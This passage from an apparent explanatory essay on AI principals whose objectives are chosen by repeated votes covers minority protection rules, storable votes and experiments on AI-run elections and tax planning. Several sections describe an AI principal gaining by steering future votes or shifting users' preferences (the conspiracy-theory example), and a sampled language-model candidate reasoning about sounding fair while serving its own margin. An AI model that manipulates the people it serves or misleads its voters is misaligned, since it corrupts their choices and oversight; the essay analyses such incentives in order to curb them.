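| 2 | 0.096 | +5 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 3 | 0.008 | +9 | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Each agent loses 0.2 on average in the trial round. If the planner chooses in the second round, each agent gains an average of 0.312, for a net gain of 0.112. If the agents decide by majority vote instead, the average gain is only 0.184, for a net loss of 0.016. All three agents face the same odds beforehand, so they all vote against the trial.

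An agent that could decide alone after the trial would have an expected payoff of 0.4, because it would keep the objective only if it gained. Sharing the decision reduces this in two ways, which Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, calls winner frustration and the loser trap. With probability 0.128, the agent gains but the other two vote to drop the objective, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.384. With probability 0.032, it loses but the other two vote to keep the objective, which lowers its expected payoff by another 0.032. Subtracting both from 0.4 leaves −0.016.

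The result depends on how long the group can use what it learns. If the second vote settled two further rounds instead of one, the trial would be worth +0.168 per agent and everyone would support it.

In Strulovici's model, the group can switch at any moment between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays everyone the same, while the risky option pays some agents more and others nothing. Those who benefit find out at random times, and anyone who hasn't found out grows more pessimistic as they wait. Under majority rule, the group abandons the risky option sooner than an agent deciding alone would, and never later than a planner who maximises total welfare.

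The gap can be large. In one of his examples, the safe option yields 1 per unit of time and the risky one yields an average of 10 to those it suits. An agent deciding alone would keep the risky option until its chance of benefiting fell to 1 per cent, while one that ignored the value of learning would stop at 10 per cent. When the known winners are one short of a majority, his formula gives a stopping point of 1.1 per cent for three agents, 2.5 per cent for 17 and 8.2 per cent for 101. In a very large group, each agent has so little control over later votes that it gains almost nothing by learning whether the risky option suits it.

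Fast learning doesn't always solve this. With the payoffs and odds of the three-agent trial, a group of 33 in Strulovici's model would refuse the new option even if its winners emerged almost immediately and the group could use it forever. The winners emerge one at a time, so the agents still unsure would stop the trial before the winners formed a majority.

When one agent gets good news about the new option, the others usually become more willing to continue with it, because a later vote is less likely to drop an option that has another supporter. But if the news gives the agents who benefit from the option a majority, the others are worse off because they can no longer stop it.

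Majorities can also keep a new objective for too long. Suppose the objective benefits most agents, but occasionally one of them turns out to be seriously harmed by it. The agents who haven't been harmed may keep voting for it, even though the victims' losses outweigh everyone else's gains.

When agents may learn either that they gain or that they lose from a new option, a group may even reject one with a higher expected payoff than the current option. Suppose one agent in a group of three learns that it gains. A second winner would then create a majority for the new option, and the third agent would have to accept it even at a loss, so the two unsure agents vote to end the trial early. If one agent instead learns that it loses, the other two can safely continue, because the new option will be kept only if both want it. Each agent therefore expects the trial to tend to continue when it loses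 but end when it gains.

### Letting a trial run its course

A different threshold can solve the problem in the three-agent trial. If one vote is enough to keep the new objective, the group makes the same choices as the planner, and the trial is worth +0.112 per agent. If keeping it requires a unanimous vote, the trial's value falls to −0.176 per agent. Committing to both rounds in advance lowers it further to −0.4, because the group can't use what it learns.

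But a one-vote threshold isn't always right. If each loser lost 2 instead of 1, a single winner would no longer outweigh two losers, and a simple majority would make the same choices as the planner. Strulovici proves that any fixed threshold does worse than any other under some combination of payoffs and odds.

A threshold that rises over time works better in his main model, where news about the risky option is always good. The group needs only a few votes to continue at first and more later, because more winners should have emerged by then if the option is worth keeping. With a suitable schedule, the group makes exactly the planner's choices. Agents who all face the same odds would agree to these choices at the start, because the choices maximise each agent's expected payoff.

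The agents have to fix the schedule in advance. If each vote also sets the threshold for the next one, the agents who are still unsure can choose a threshold that suits them and ignore those who have already gained. A designer who allows agents to amend the voting procedure should therefore exempt trials already under way from any amendment.

*Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study, suggests some caution about giving up later votes. It compared majority rule with a rule that allowed no vote partway through a trial, which was in theory the best rule for the study's version of the problem. Groups did better under majority rule, where players' mistakes seemed to do less harm. A vote during a trial may discourage agents from starting it, but it also lets them stop if starting was a mistake.

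### Agents who act with the next vote in mind

An agent can influence a vote without misreporting anything on its ballot. Suppose agent 1 earns 12 under policy A and 8 under policy B, while agent 2 earns 5 under A and 5.5 under B. Agent 2 has therefore voted for the minimum, and the principal has adopted B. Agent 1 is one of agent 2's main customers, and by buying elsewhere it can reduce agent 2's income under B to 4.8, though it loses 1 itself. If agent 2 expects this to continue, it will vote for the sum next time.

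Agent 1 gives up 1 in this round to gain 4 in every round under A. Steering of this kind pays if

cost < q × gain per round × number of rounds the result lasts

where q is the probability that it changes the result. If the agents vote every round, agent 1 benefits as long as q is above 0.25. If they vote every five rounds, it can wait until the last round before a vote, and q only has to be above 0.05. Less frequent votes give agents fewer opportunities to steer but make each one more valuable.

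The designer can make steering more expensive by publishing each agent's average income over the whole period between votes. If agent 2 votes based on a five-round average, agent 1 has to buy elsewhere for four rounds to bring that average below 5. This raises agent 1's cost to 4, and q has to be above 0.2. But averages also delay the response to real changes in income.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) reports simulations of agents who distort what an incentive scheme learns about their preferences. In one case, manipulation was profitable even after its costs, with an average advantage of £0.08 per time slot over 18 slots. Because this figure comes from a personal incentive scheme, it is a poor guide to how much agents could gain or lose in a vote.

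### A principal that gains from easier voters

The principal's rules affect every agent, so the principal has more power over the next vote than any single agent does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem in AI systems that serve one person whose preferences they can change.

In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He dislikes this at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at +100. If the system is scored by Bob's preferences at each moment, influencing him raises its total score over any period longer than two steps.

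Scoring the system by Bob's initial preferences removes its incentive to convert him. However, if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring such a system, and each one either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the system can do nothing. A dynamic voting scheme is somewhat like scoring by current preferences, and a static scheme is somewhat like scoring by initial ones.

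A principal can have a reason to steer votes simply because its objectives use different scales. Suppose it is maximising the sum of incomes in round 1, and policy A gives incomes of 12, 6 and 3. Agent 2's trade is about to decline. If the principal does nothing, agent 2 will vote for maximising the minimum income, and the principal will have to adopt policy B, which gives a total of 18.5 and a minimum of 5. If the principal spends 4 units of round 1's income on supporting agent 2's trade, agent 2 will vote for the sum again and round 2 will bring another 21.

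| What the principal maximises | Score without the subsidy | Score with the subsidy | The subsidy pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1's objective in round 1 only | 21 | 17 | 0 |
| Each round's own objective, added up | 21 + 5 = 26 | 17 + 21 = 38 | 16 |
| Round 1's objective in both rounds | 21 + 18.5 = 39.5 | 17 + 21 = 38 | 2.5 |

A principal that adds up each round's own objective will pay for the subsidy only because the subsidy leads to an objective that produces bigger numbers. It lowers total income over the two rounds from 39.5 to 38 and leaves agent 3 with 3 instead of 5 in round 2.

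The designer can correct for scale by scoring each round as a share of the best result attainable under that round's objective. The principal then scores 2 without the subsidy and about 1.8 with it. But if it has learnt to reach only 80 per cent of the best result under the minimum, it also scores 1.8 without the subsidy, so it has almost no reason to avoid steering. Whatever scale the designer uses, a principal that plans across votes benefits when agents choose an objective it already serves well.

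### What a short horizon costs

A principal that maximises only the current round's score, as in Zhang and colleagues' framework, has no reason to pay for the subsidy because the next vote doesn't affect that score. The designer also has to keep to this single-round objective during training. If the designer tests several principals over many rounds and keeps the one with the highest total score, it may be one that steers votes, even if each was built to maximise only the current round's score.

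A short horizon doesn't remove every reason for influence, and Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon can create new reasons. For example, a principal could raise this round's output by promising agents rewards that it won't deliver. A principal that looked further ahead might avoid this because the agents would stop trusting it once it broke its promise.

The principal also stops planning ahead, as with the shared lake. Suppose the agents can catch 10 units of fish this round and 4 the next, or 7 this round and 9 the next. A principal that considers only this round chooses the first plan and gets 14 units in total instead of 16.

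An objective that values the fish left in the water corrects this without a longer horizon. If it counts the next round's possible catch, the plans score 14 and 16, and the principal chooses the second. The principal can then protect the lake without gaining anything from a particular result in the next vote. This works only if the agents can value the remaining fish in a way that doesn't depend on how they are likely to vote.

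Where the principal needs to plan across votes, the designer can limit its influence directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast an AI system may shift a person's preferences. The designer measures the shift by comparing the preferences expected under the system's policy with those expected under a baseline policy. If nobody can observe the preferences, the designer can instead compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation.

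In a voting scheme, that fixed situation could be a trial ballot on the same objectives. The designer would estimate how agents would vote under the principal's planned rules and under a baseline, such as last round's rules. In the subsidy example, agent 2 would vote for the sum under one set of rules and the minimum under the other, so the subsidy changes one vote in three and a strict limit would forbid it.

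The choice of baseline largely determines what the limit prevents. If the baseline were the previous result, the principal would have to keep agents voting as they did before, whatever they had learnt since. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of a similar effect in AI assistants that aim to satisfy a user's current preferences, since widespread use could keep people holding values they would otherwise have given up. If the baseline is instead last round's rules, agents can still change their minds on their own.

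Even then, the limit doesn't distinguish manipulation from good policy. Supporting agent 2's trade might be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to the vote, and it would still change agent 2's ballot. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the same numbers in their models can describe both influence that people would resent and influence they would welcome. The agents are better placed to judge, so before each major rule change, the principal should publish its forecast of how the change will affect the next vote.

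## Protecting minorities over many rounds

Voting again every round gives each agent another chance to win, but an agent that is always in the minority loses every time. In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 outvote agent 3 each time, so the principal keeps applying policy A (12, 6, 3) instead of policy B (8, 5.5, 5). After ten rounds, agent 3 has 30, whereas B would have given it 50.

Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, study groups like this, in which a smaller side always wants the opposite of what the larger side wants. In their example, 55 people face 45 on three separate issues:

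| Issue | Gain to each majority member from winning | Gain to each minority member from winning | Total for the majority | Total for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

The majority wins all three votes, for a total gain of 330. If the minority won issue 3, the total would be 410. Trading votes can't produce this result, because the majority already wins every vote and any trade would leave it worse off.

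Protecting a minority doesn't always raise total income. Each round of B lowers the three agents' combined income by 2.5, so fairness is the only reason to protect agent 3.

### Giving losers more weight

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) starts with five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. A weekly majority vote always picks French, though it would seem fair to eat Indian food 40 per cent of the time. Under a perpetual voting rule, each vote takes earlier results into account. Lackner's rules use approval ballots, and in most of them the option whose supporters have the most combined weight wins. After each vote, the losing agents gain weight relative to the winners.

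A simple rule of this kind adds 1 to each loser's weight and resets each winner's weight to 1. Ties go to the side with the agent that has gone longest without a win.

| Round | Weights of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Support for A | Support for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | B, on the tie-break |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | B, on the tie-break |

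The policies keep alternating, so one of the three agents, agent 3, decides half the rounds. If ties went to A, the results would repeat A, A, B, and agent 3 would decide a third of them. The tie-break is only part of the problem, because the results also alternate when eight agents split five to three, which produces no ties.

A rule that helps losers can therefore help them too much, so a designer has to compare its results with each side's share of the agents. Lackner's test, simple proportionality, assumes that n agents each approve one option and never change their minds. Each option must then win as many of the n rounds as it has supporters. The rule in the table passes with three agents, because A, B, A is the right result, but it fails with eight. A designer should run the test for many more rounds than there are agents.

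Lackner compares eight rules. Perpetual Reset is the rule in the table, except that it settles ties by a fixed order of the options.

| Rule | An agent's weight | Passes simple proportionality | Unanimous votes leave other results unchanged | Limits losing streaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Always 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual PAV | 1 / (wins + 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Equality | So much higher for agents with fewer wins that one outweighs all those with more | No | Yes | No |
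| Perpetual Unit-Cost | Rises by 1 after a loss and stays the same after a win | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Reset | Rises by 1 after a loss and returns to 1 after a win | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Nash | None: the rule maximises the product of all agents' wins | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Quota | Wins the agent is due, minus wins it has had | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Rises by 1 every round, but the winners together pay n | Yes | Yes | Yes |

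Perpetual Consensus is the only rule that meets all three conditions. In the three-agent example, A wins the first round, so agents 1 and 2 each lose 1.5 in weight and then gain 1, which leaves them at 0.5. Agent 3 now has 2 and wins the second round for B. It then loses 3 and gains 1, which leaves it at 0, while agents 1 and 2 rise to 1.5. A wins the third round, which returns everyone to 1, so the pattern A, B, A repeats and agent 3 decides a third of the rounds.

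*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) reports a proof by Lackner and Maly that no rule passes the proportionality test if its weights depend only on how often each agent has lost. Suppose four of six agents want the utilitarian objective, one wants the Nash objective and one wants the egalitarian one. Under Perpetual Unit-Cost, which counts only losses, the utilitarian objective wins five of the first six rounds and one of the other two wins none. Perpetual PAV, which counts wins, gives the proportional split of four, one and one.

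The condition on unanimous votes prevents a form of agenda control. Under Perpetual Reset, a unanimous vote returns every agent's weight to 1. If the principal adds an item that everyone supports after each contested vote, agent 3 loses its extra weight before the next contested vote, and A wins every contested vote. The limit on losing streaks doesn't help, because agent 3 counts as a winner whenever the vote is unanimous.

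That limit also allows long losing streaks in large groups. Under Perpetual Reset with n agents, no agent can lose 2n − 2 rounds in a row, which is 38 rounds for 20 agents. Lackner's bound for Perpetual Consensus grows with the square of n and is 115 rounds for 20 agents.

Lackner also ran 10,000 simulations in which groups of 6 and 14 voters made 20 decisions, each with five new options. He measured how often voters had won at least as many decisions as they were due, and how equally influence was spread. Perpetual Quota did well on both measures, while approval voting, Perpetual Equality and a lottery did badly. Most other settings he tried gave similar results. The simulated voters all voted honestly, which matters because voters can gain by lying in a particular way under rules of this kind.

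### Losing on purpose

An agent whose side will win anyway can vote for the other side to gain the extra weight given to losers. Suppose six agents want A and three want B, and the group uses the simple rule with the tie-break for long-term losers. If everyone votes honestly, A and B win alternate rounds. But if one supporter of A votes for B in the first round, A still wins five to four, and that agent's weight rises to 2. In the second round it votes for A, which wins seven to six. B wins the third round and the pattern can start again, so A wins two rounds in three instead of one in two.

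The trick is risky because B would win the first round if two supporters of A tried it. Lackner expects the incentive to try it to be strongest under Perpetual Reset, where an agent loses all its extra weight when it wins, and weak under Perpetual Quota when the winning option has broad support.

### What each group is due

Simple proportionality covers only agents whose preferences never change. Researchers who study temporal voting, or voting on a series of decisions, have developed conditions that also apply when agents agree in some rounds and disagree in others. One such condition, extended justified representation (EJR), applies to any group whose members all approve a common option in each of t rounds. If the group makes up a share s of all agents, at least one member must be satisfied with the results of at least s × t rounds, rounded down.

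Over ten rounds, agents 1 and 2 are due six wins (two thirds of ten, rounded down) and agent 3 is due three. Alternating between A and B gives each side five wins, which fails the condition. Perpetual Consensus gives agents 1 and 2 seven wins and agent 3 three, which meets it.

The exact share isn't always possible, so EJR protects groups and requires only one satisfied member in each. Suppose four agents vote on two yes-or-no questions, and each has a different pair of answers. Whatever the group decides, one agent loses both votes, although half the agents, including itself, voted its way on each question.

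Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, show that two stronger conditions, EJR+ and full justified representation, can also be met in every series of votes. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, find that checking whether a result is proportional is harder for a series of decisions than for electing a committee. EJR+ is an exception. According to *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026), a computer can both find and check results that satisfy it in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. According to the same paper, it is still unknown whether results that satisfy full justified representation can be found in polynomial time.

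Most of this work uses approval ballots, but *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) uses ranked ballots, which suit a vote on three or more objectives better. EJR and EJR+ still count a win on a trivial matter the same as a win on a vital one.

### Maximising the product of total utilities

If agents report utilities instead of approvals, a voting rule can account for how much each decision matters to them. In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer (2017) aim to maximise the product of the utilities that agents accumulate over all rounds, which differs from maximising the product in each round. Suppose two agents choose each round between three options, which give them utilities of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1 and 1. The third option has the highest product in any single round, but the agents average 1.5 each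 if they alternate between the first two.

Since nobody knows which options later rounds will bring, the researchers propose two rules that look only at the past and the current round. Greedy picks the option that makes the product of the totals as high as possible at the end of the round. Proportional Fair divides each agent's gain by what the agent already has and picks the option with the highest sum. If two agents have totals of 1 and 3, the rules can disagree:

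| Option | Gains | Greedy: product of new totals | Proportional Fair: sum of relative gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 3 | 3 × 6 = 18 | 2/1 + 3/3 = 3 |
| Second | 3 and 1 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3/1 + 1/3 ≈ 3.33 |

Greedy and Proportional Fair both give priority to agents that have nothing yet. Greedy first gives as many agents as possible a positive total, while Proportional Fair may leave an agent at zero even when an option would have given every agent something.

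In the three-agent example, Greedy chooses B first and then alternates between A and B. After ten rounds the agents have totals of 100, 57.5 and 40, and no mix of A and B gives a higher product. Agent 3 again gets its preferred option in half the rounds, but here it does so because of its stake, as B gives it two thirds more income than A.

Moving the zero point can change which option has the highest product, as in a single vote. If each agent counts only what it earns above what its worse policy would give it, agents 1 and 2 gain nothing from B and agent 3 gains nothing from A. The product is then highest with seven rounds of A and three of B, close to the agents' two-to-one split. A designer who uses the product therefore has to choose the zero point before the first round.

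The choice also affects a guarantee that Freeman and colleagues discuss. It isn't always possible to give each of n agents at least 1/n of what it would get by deciding every round alone, but the highest product comes close: each agent would reach that level if it could decide one particular round. Measured in plain income, this guarantee doesn't protect agent 3, because one third of 50 is about 16.7 and the agent gets 30 even if it loses every vote.

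The researchers tested both rules on records of 12 computer programs that competed for two boosts of electrical power in each of 497 rounds. Each rule reached about 80 per cent of the best product attainable with full knowledge of the future. A loss of only about 2 per cent for each of the 12 programs would be enough to produce that 20 per cent gap.

An earlier version, *Fair Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, includes a harder case with 20 simulated agents, half of whom had most to gain in the early rounds and half in the later ones. The best plan was to favour the first group early and the second group later. Greedy and Proportional Fair compensated the second group too soon and reached less than 30 per cent of the best product. An algorithm from convex optimisation reached over 60 per cent, but it did poorly on the power data.

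Under both rules, agents have a reason to understate what they gain, because an agent that claims to get little from the winning option receives priority later. Freeman and colleagues do not expect any rule to be both fair and strategy-proof in general, because nobody can tell an agent that understates its gains from one that is really unhappy.

### Saving votes for what matters

Agents can also decide when to use their influence. Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, considers a committee that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can cast it or save it. A member who saves the votes from the first two meetings can cast three at the third.

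With two members, two meetings and stakes spread evenly between 0 and 1, each member does best to vote at the first meeting only if its stake is at least 0.5. The members' gain over a coin toss is then 12.5 per cent larger than under ordinary voting. Casella proves that two members always benefit on average, whatever the number of meetings.

In a committee of three or five members that meets twice, storing votes makes the average member slightly worse off when stakes are spread evenly. Everyone casts all their remaining votes at the last meeting, so a member who saved a vote may win there without caring much about the decision. Casella's calculations suggest that the scheme works better with more members, more meetings or fewer extreme preferences.

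In the example with 55 and 45 people, suppose everyone starts with three votes. If the majority spreads its 165 votes evenly across the three issues, the minority can put all 135 of its votes on issue 3 and win it. To be sure of stopping this, the majority would have to put at least 136 votes on issue 3, which it cares about least, leaving only 29 for the other two.

Agent 3 benefits less because its stake is the same in every round. If agents 1 and 2 cast one vote each per round, agent 3 can save its votes for two rounds and win the third by three votes to two. But agents 1 and 2 can save too, and together they receive twice as many votes. Storable votes protect a minority that cares much more about some rounds than others, but a minority with constant stakes needs a rule that guarantees it a share.

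In laboratory experiments, Casella and colleagues found that minorities won some votes and that total payoffs were close to the theoretical prediction. Participants often cast the wrong number of votes but usually cast more when they had more at stake, as did participants in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006). Mistakes hurt minority members more, since the majority was likely to win anyway.

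### A budget for strong claims

The Clarke tax uses payments to stop agents from exaggerating their stakes. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) do this without money by limiting how often an agent can make each claim. In their example, two agents each prefer one of two options, either weakly (1) or strongly (2), and each agent's four possible preferences are equally likely. In a quarter of decisions, the agents disagree and one cares twice as much as the other, but an ordinary vote would tie and be settled by a coin toss.

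Now suppose the agents face 20 such decisions. Each agent must report a strong preference for the first option exactly five times, a weak preference for the first five times, a weak preference for the second five times, and a strong preference for the second five times. For each decision, the rule treats the reports as true and picks the option with the higher total. An agent that exaggerates on one decision has to understate its preference on another, so it does best to save its strong reports for the decisions it cares about most. It may still have to misreport a little, for example if it has strong preferences on 12 decisions instead of 10.

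Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of decisions grows, the share of forced lies approaches zero and the results approach those the designer wanted. Coalitions can gain almost nothing. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper but confirms the theorem.

The designer has to know in advance how often each agent holds each preference, and an agent's preferences in one decision must be independent of its preferences in the others. Agents also report on all the decisions at once, whereas in a dynamic scheme they don't yet know what they will want in later rounds. More importantly for agent 3, the method makes reports honest but doesn't make the outcome fair. If the designer wants the highest total income, honest reports lead to A every time.

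### Records, newcomers and departures

All four methods need an accurate record of the past, and each has trouble when the group changes.

| Method | What someone must record | Main way to manipulate it | When agents join or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual voting | Each agent's wins or current weight | Vote against an option that will win anyway | Newcomers may have far more weight than long-standing members |
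| Product of totals | Each agent's accumulated utility | Understate gains from the winning option | A newcomer with a total of zero takes priority over everyone |
| Storable votes | Each agent's unspent votes | Schedule issues so that opponents spend their votes early | Newcomers have no savings, and agents about to leave can spend everything |
| Linked decisions | The reports each agent has left | Mislead the designer about how often one has strong preferences | Each budget has to fit the number of rounds an agent will take part in |

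Under Perpetual PAV, an agent with nine wins has a weight of 0.1, so one newcomer outweighs nine such agents. Starting newcomers at the group's average number of wins avoids this. The designer should also attach win records to operators instead of accounts, or an agent that has won often could clear its record by rejoining under a new name.

Lackner warns that voters shouldn't gain an unfair advantage by abstaining, as they would if each missed vote counted as a loss. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes stand-ins for absent voters. A software agent could leave a ballot to be used in its absence.

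Casella doesn't let members borrow future votes, partly because borrowing could use up their successors' influence. Her scheme is also weak near the end, when members with few votes left may want to renegotiate.

### Protection without repeated votes

A static scheme can produce the same divisions of income if the objective itself protects the minority. Over ten rounds, the three agents would earn:

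| Repeated votes | Fixed objective with the same result | Rounds of A | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Sum | 10 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 210 |
| Perpetual Consensus | Sum, with at least 36 for each agent | 7 | 108 | 58.5 | 36 | 202.5 |
| The simple rule that alternates | Product of ten-round incomes | 5 | 100 | 57.5 | 40 | 197.5 |
| – | Minimum, or product of each round's incomes | 0 | 80 | 55 | 50 | 185 |

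The fixed objectives have an advantage when switching between A and B reduces the agents' income. Suppose each switch takes 1.5 from every agent. The alternating rule switches nine times in ten rounds, which reduces agent 3's income from 40 to 26.5. Perpetual Consensus switches six times and leaves it with 27. Under both rules, agent 3 gets less than the 30 it would have had by losing every vote. A principal with a fixed objective can group the rounds of B together and switch only once, which would leave agent 3 with 38.5 if there are five rounds of B or 34.5 if there are three. A dynamic scheme can get some of this benefit by making its rounds longer.

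A guaranteed income has the same weakness as an income trigger for new votes: agent 3 can activate it by working less. Guaranteeing three rounds of B in every ten avoids this, but the guarantee won't adjust if agent 3's needs change. The rounds of B should come first, since agents 1 and 2 might otherwise vote to end the arrangement after their seven rounds of A.

The majority also has little reason to adopt these protections, so the designer has to set the guarantee before the vote or let the agents choose it before they know which of them will be in the minority.

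## Testing a scheme before relying on it

No published experiment seems to have compared a single vote on a principal's objective with repeated votes. In the closest studies, people or programs vote on something else, or they vote so often that nobody can tell what the result of a single vote would have been. These studies still help a designer choose which comparisons to simulate before anyone's income depends on the scheme.

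### People who voted on how to share money

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes a DeepMind experiment in which people played an investment game for real money. The group shared out its proceeds under two rules, one designed by people and the other by a system trained with reinforcement learning to win the players' votes. The system's rule reduced differences in starting wealth and penalised free riders, who contribute little and still collect a share. It won the majority vote and was also more popular than several standard rules.

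Because the researchers trained the system to win votes, its popularity is weak evidence that the outcome was good in other ways. If the three agents from the earlier examples were the voters, such a system would choose policy C, which leaves agent 3 with nothing. The winning rule in the experiment helped poorer players, but where most players start with less, such a rule could win a majority through self-interest alone.

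Zhang and colleagues mention a second project from 2022, *HCMD-zero* by Balaguer and colleagues, which also learns rules from data and aims for majority approval. In later experiments, simulated voters chose between traffic goals, tax planners, leaders and laws.

### A junction that polls drivers every five seconds

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, came closest to a vote on the objective. They simulated a junction of two one-way roads where a program controls the lights and polls approaching drivers every five seconds. Half of all drivers want the program to minimise stops for everyone, and the other half want it to minimise waiting. Each run covers an hour, which allows 720 votes, and the researchers did 100 runs at each of six traffic levels.

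The program can change its objective this often because the researchers trained a separate network for each goal in advance. Each network rates two actions, keeping the lights as they are and switching them, and the program rescales each network's ratings so they add up to 1. Under majority voting, the program follows only the winning goal's network. Under proportional voting, it weights each network's ratings by its goal's share of the votes.

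Suppose 60 per cent of the drivers at the junction vote for fewer stops and the rest vote for less waiting. The network for stops gives keeping the lights as they are a score of 0.55 and switching them 0.45, while the network for waiting gives 0.2 and 0.8. Under majority voting, the lights stay as they are. Under proportional voting, keeping them scores 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41 and switching scores 0.59, so the lights switch. The smaller group's preferred action wins because the choice matters much more for its goal.

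A program that only minimised stops never switched the lights, so one road waited forever. A program that only minimised waiting switched constantly and caused many stops. Both kinds of voting avoided these extremes. Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of the six traffic levels and equally well at one. At the remaining level, it caused fewer stops but longer waits.

The researchers also tested two fixed objectives that combined both goals. In light traffic, a formula that multiplied the two goals led to fewer stops and shorter waits than proportional voting. In heavy traffic, each formula did badly on one of these measures, while proportional voting roughly matched the better formula on both. Repeated voting can therefore do better than a fixed compromise in some conditions and worse than a well-chosen one in others.

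It is less clear that the drivers' preferences had much to do with the results. Each driver's preference is fixed, so the vote changes only when different drivers are at the junction. With preferences split evenly, chance largely determines which side has the majority. A program that picked one of the two goals at random every five seconds might have found a similar balance, but Korecki and colleagues didn't test one.

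The rescaling also makes the result depend on units again. It turns a difference of 1 between a network's two ratings into shares of about 73 and 27 per cent. If the goal's units were ten times finer, the same difference would be 10, and the shares would be almost 100 and 0 per cent. A change of units can therefore give a goal more influence even if its number of votes stays the same.

### How long a planner should wait

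In the LLM Economist's main experiments, a planner taxes 100 workers, who choose how many hours to work. The workers all run on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and Karten and colleagues drew their skills from US census data. The planner maximises the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income so that low earners count for more. Once per tax year, the planner can raise or lower the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points.

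Before they added elections, the researchers varied the length of the tax year:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Number of tax years | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | about 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | about 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | about 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | about 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | about 23 | 90.0% |

The runs with short tax years also had far fewer steps in total, so their low scores don't show that short tax years are bad. The planner had a similar number of chances to try new taxes in most of the runs, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain the low scores. But the workers had only 310 steps in which to learn when the year lasted 8 steps. A fairer test would run every setting for 6,000 steps, which would give the planner 750 tax years of 8 steps.

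Another measurement supports longer tax years. After a tax change, the workers' utility stopped improving within about 120 steps, so a year of 8 or 16 steps ends long before they have adapted. This is useful for deciding how often a principal should change its rules, but much less useful for deciding how often agents should vote, because nobody voted in this test.

### Whether elections beat a fixed tax

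Before each yearly election, the candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule. In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other. Their utility stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. The planners' shared welfare function didn't protect the third worker. One sample candidate openly reasoned about keeping its reinvestment margin high while "sounding fair to the median voter".

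Some of the gap may have another cause, such as differences in skill. To measure how much the elections contributed, one would have to run the same three workers with an unelected planner.

In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a new planner happened to set very good taxes and drifted when the taxes were poor. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can do better than static optimal taxation when workers' preferences differ.

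This is weak evidence for voting. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the advantage, and a sharp rise in one year is compatible with a poor average. The fixed tax is also hard to beat. In a test without elections, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93 per cent over current US federal rates, but the best fixed schedule the researchers found raised it by 114 per cent. They found it by searching around the planner's own solution, so a better fixed schedule may exist.

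Even a large average gain from frequent elections could come from trying more tax schedules, since every new planner resets the taxes, rather than from voters choosing well. A lottery that replaced the planner every year would also lead to more schedules being tried. If elections produced higher welfare than the lottery, the voters' choices would explain part of the gain.

A simpler alternative is to try many tax schedules and keep the best one. The planner normally has instructions both to explore new taxes and to settle on whatever has worked. Removing the instruction to explore lowered welfare from 84.9 to 77.9 per cent of the optimum, but removing the instruction to settle lowered it to 63.0 per cent. A planner with a good memory may therefore gain little from annual elections.

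### Electing a leader every round

Two studies from 2026 use language models in a simulation where agents share a renewable resource, such as fish in a lake, that runs out if they take too much. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates propose plans each round and the other agents elect a leader. The leader's plan is only advice, and each agent decides for itself how much to take.

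The researchers compared elected leaders with fixed leaders that they had assigned, and with groups that had no leader. Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more than groups without leaders and 16.7 per cent more than groups with fixed leaders. These were the results for groups of eight agents using the model GPT-4o, with instructions to be truthful:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
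|---|---|---|
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 |
| Elected every round | 178.6 | 4.5 |
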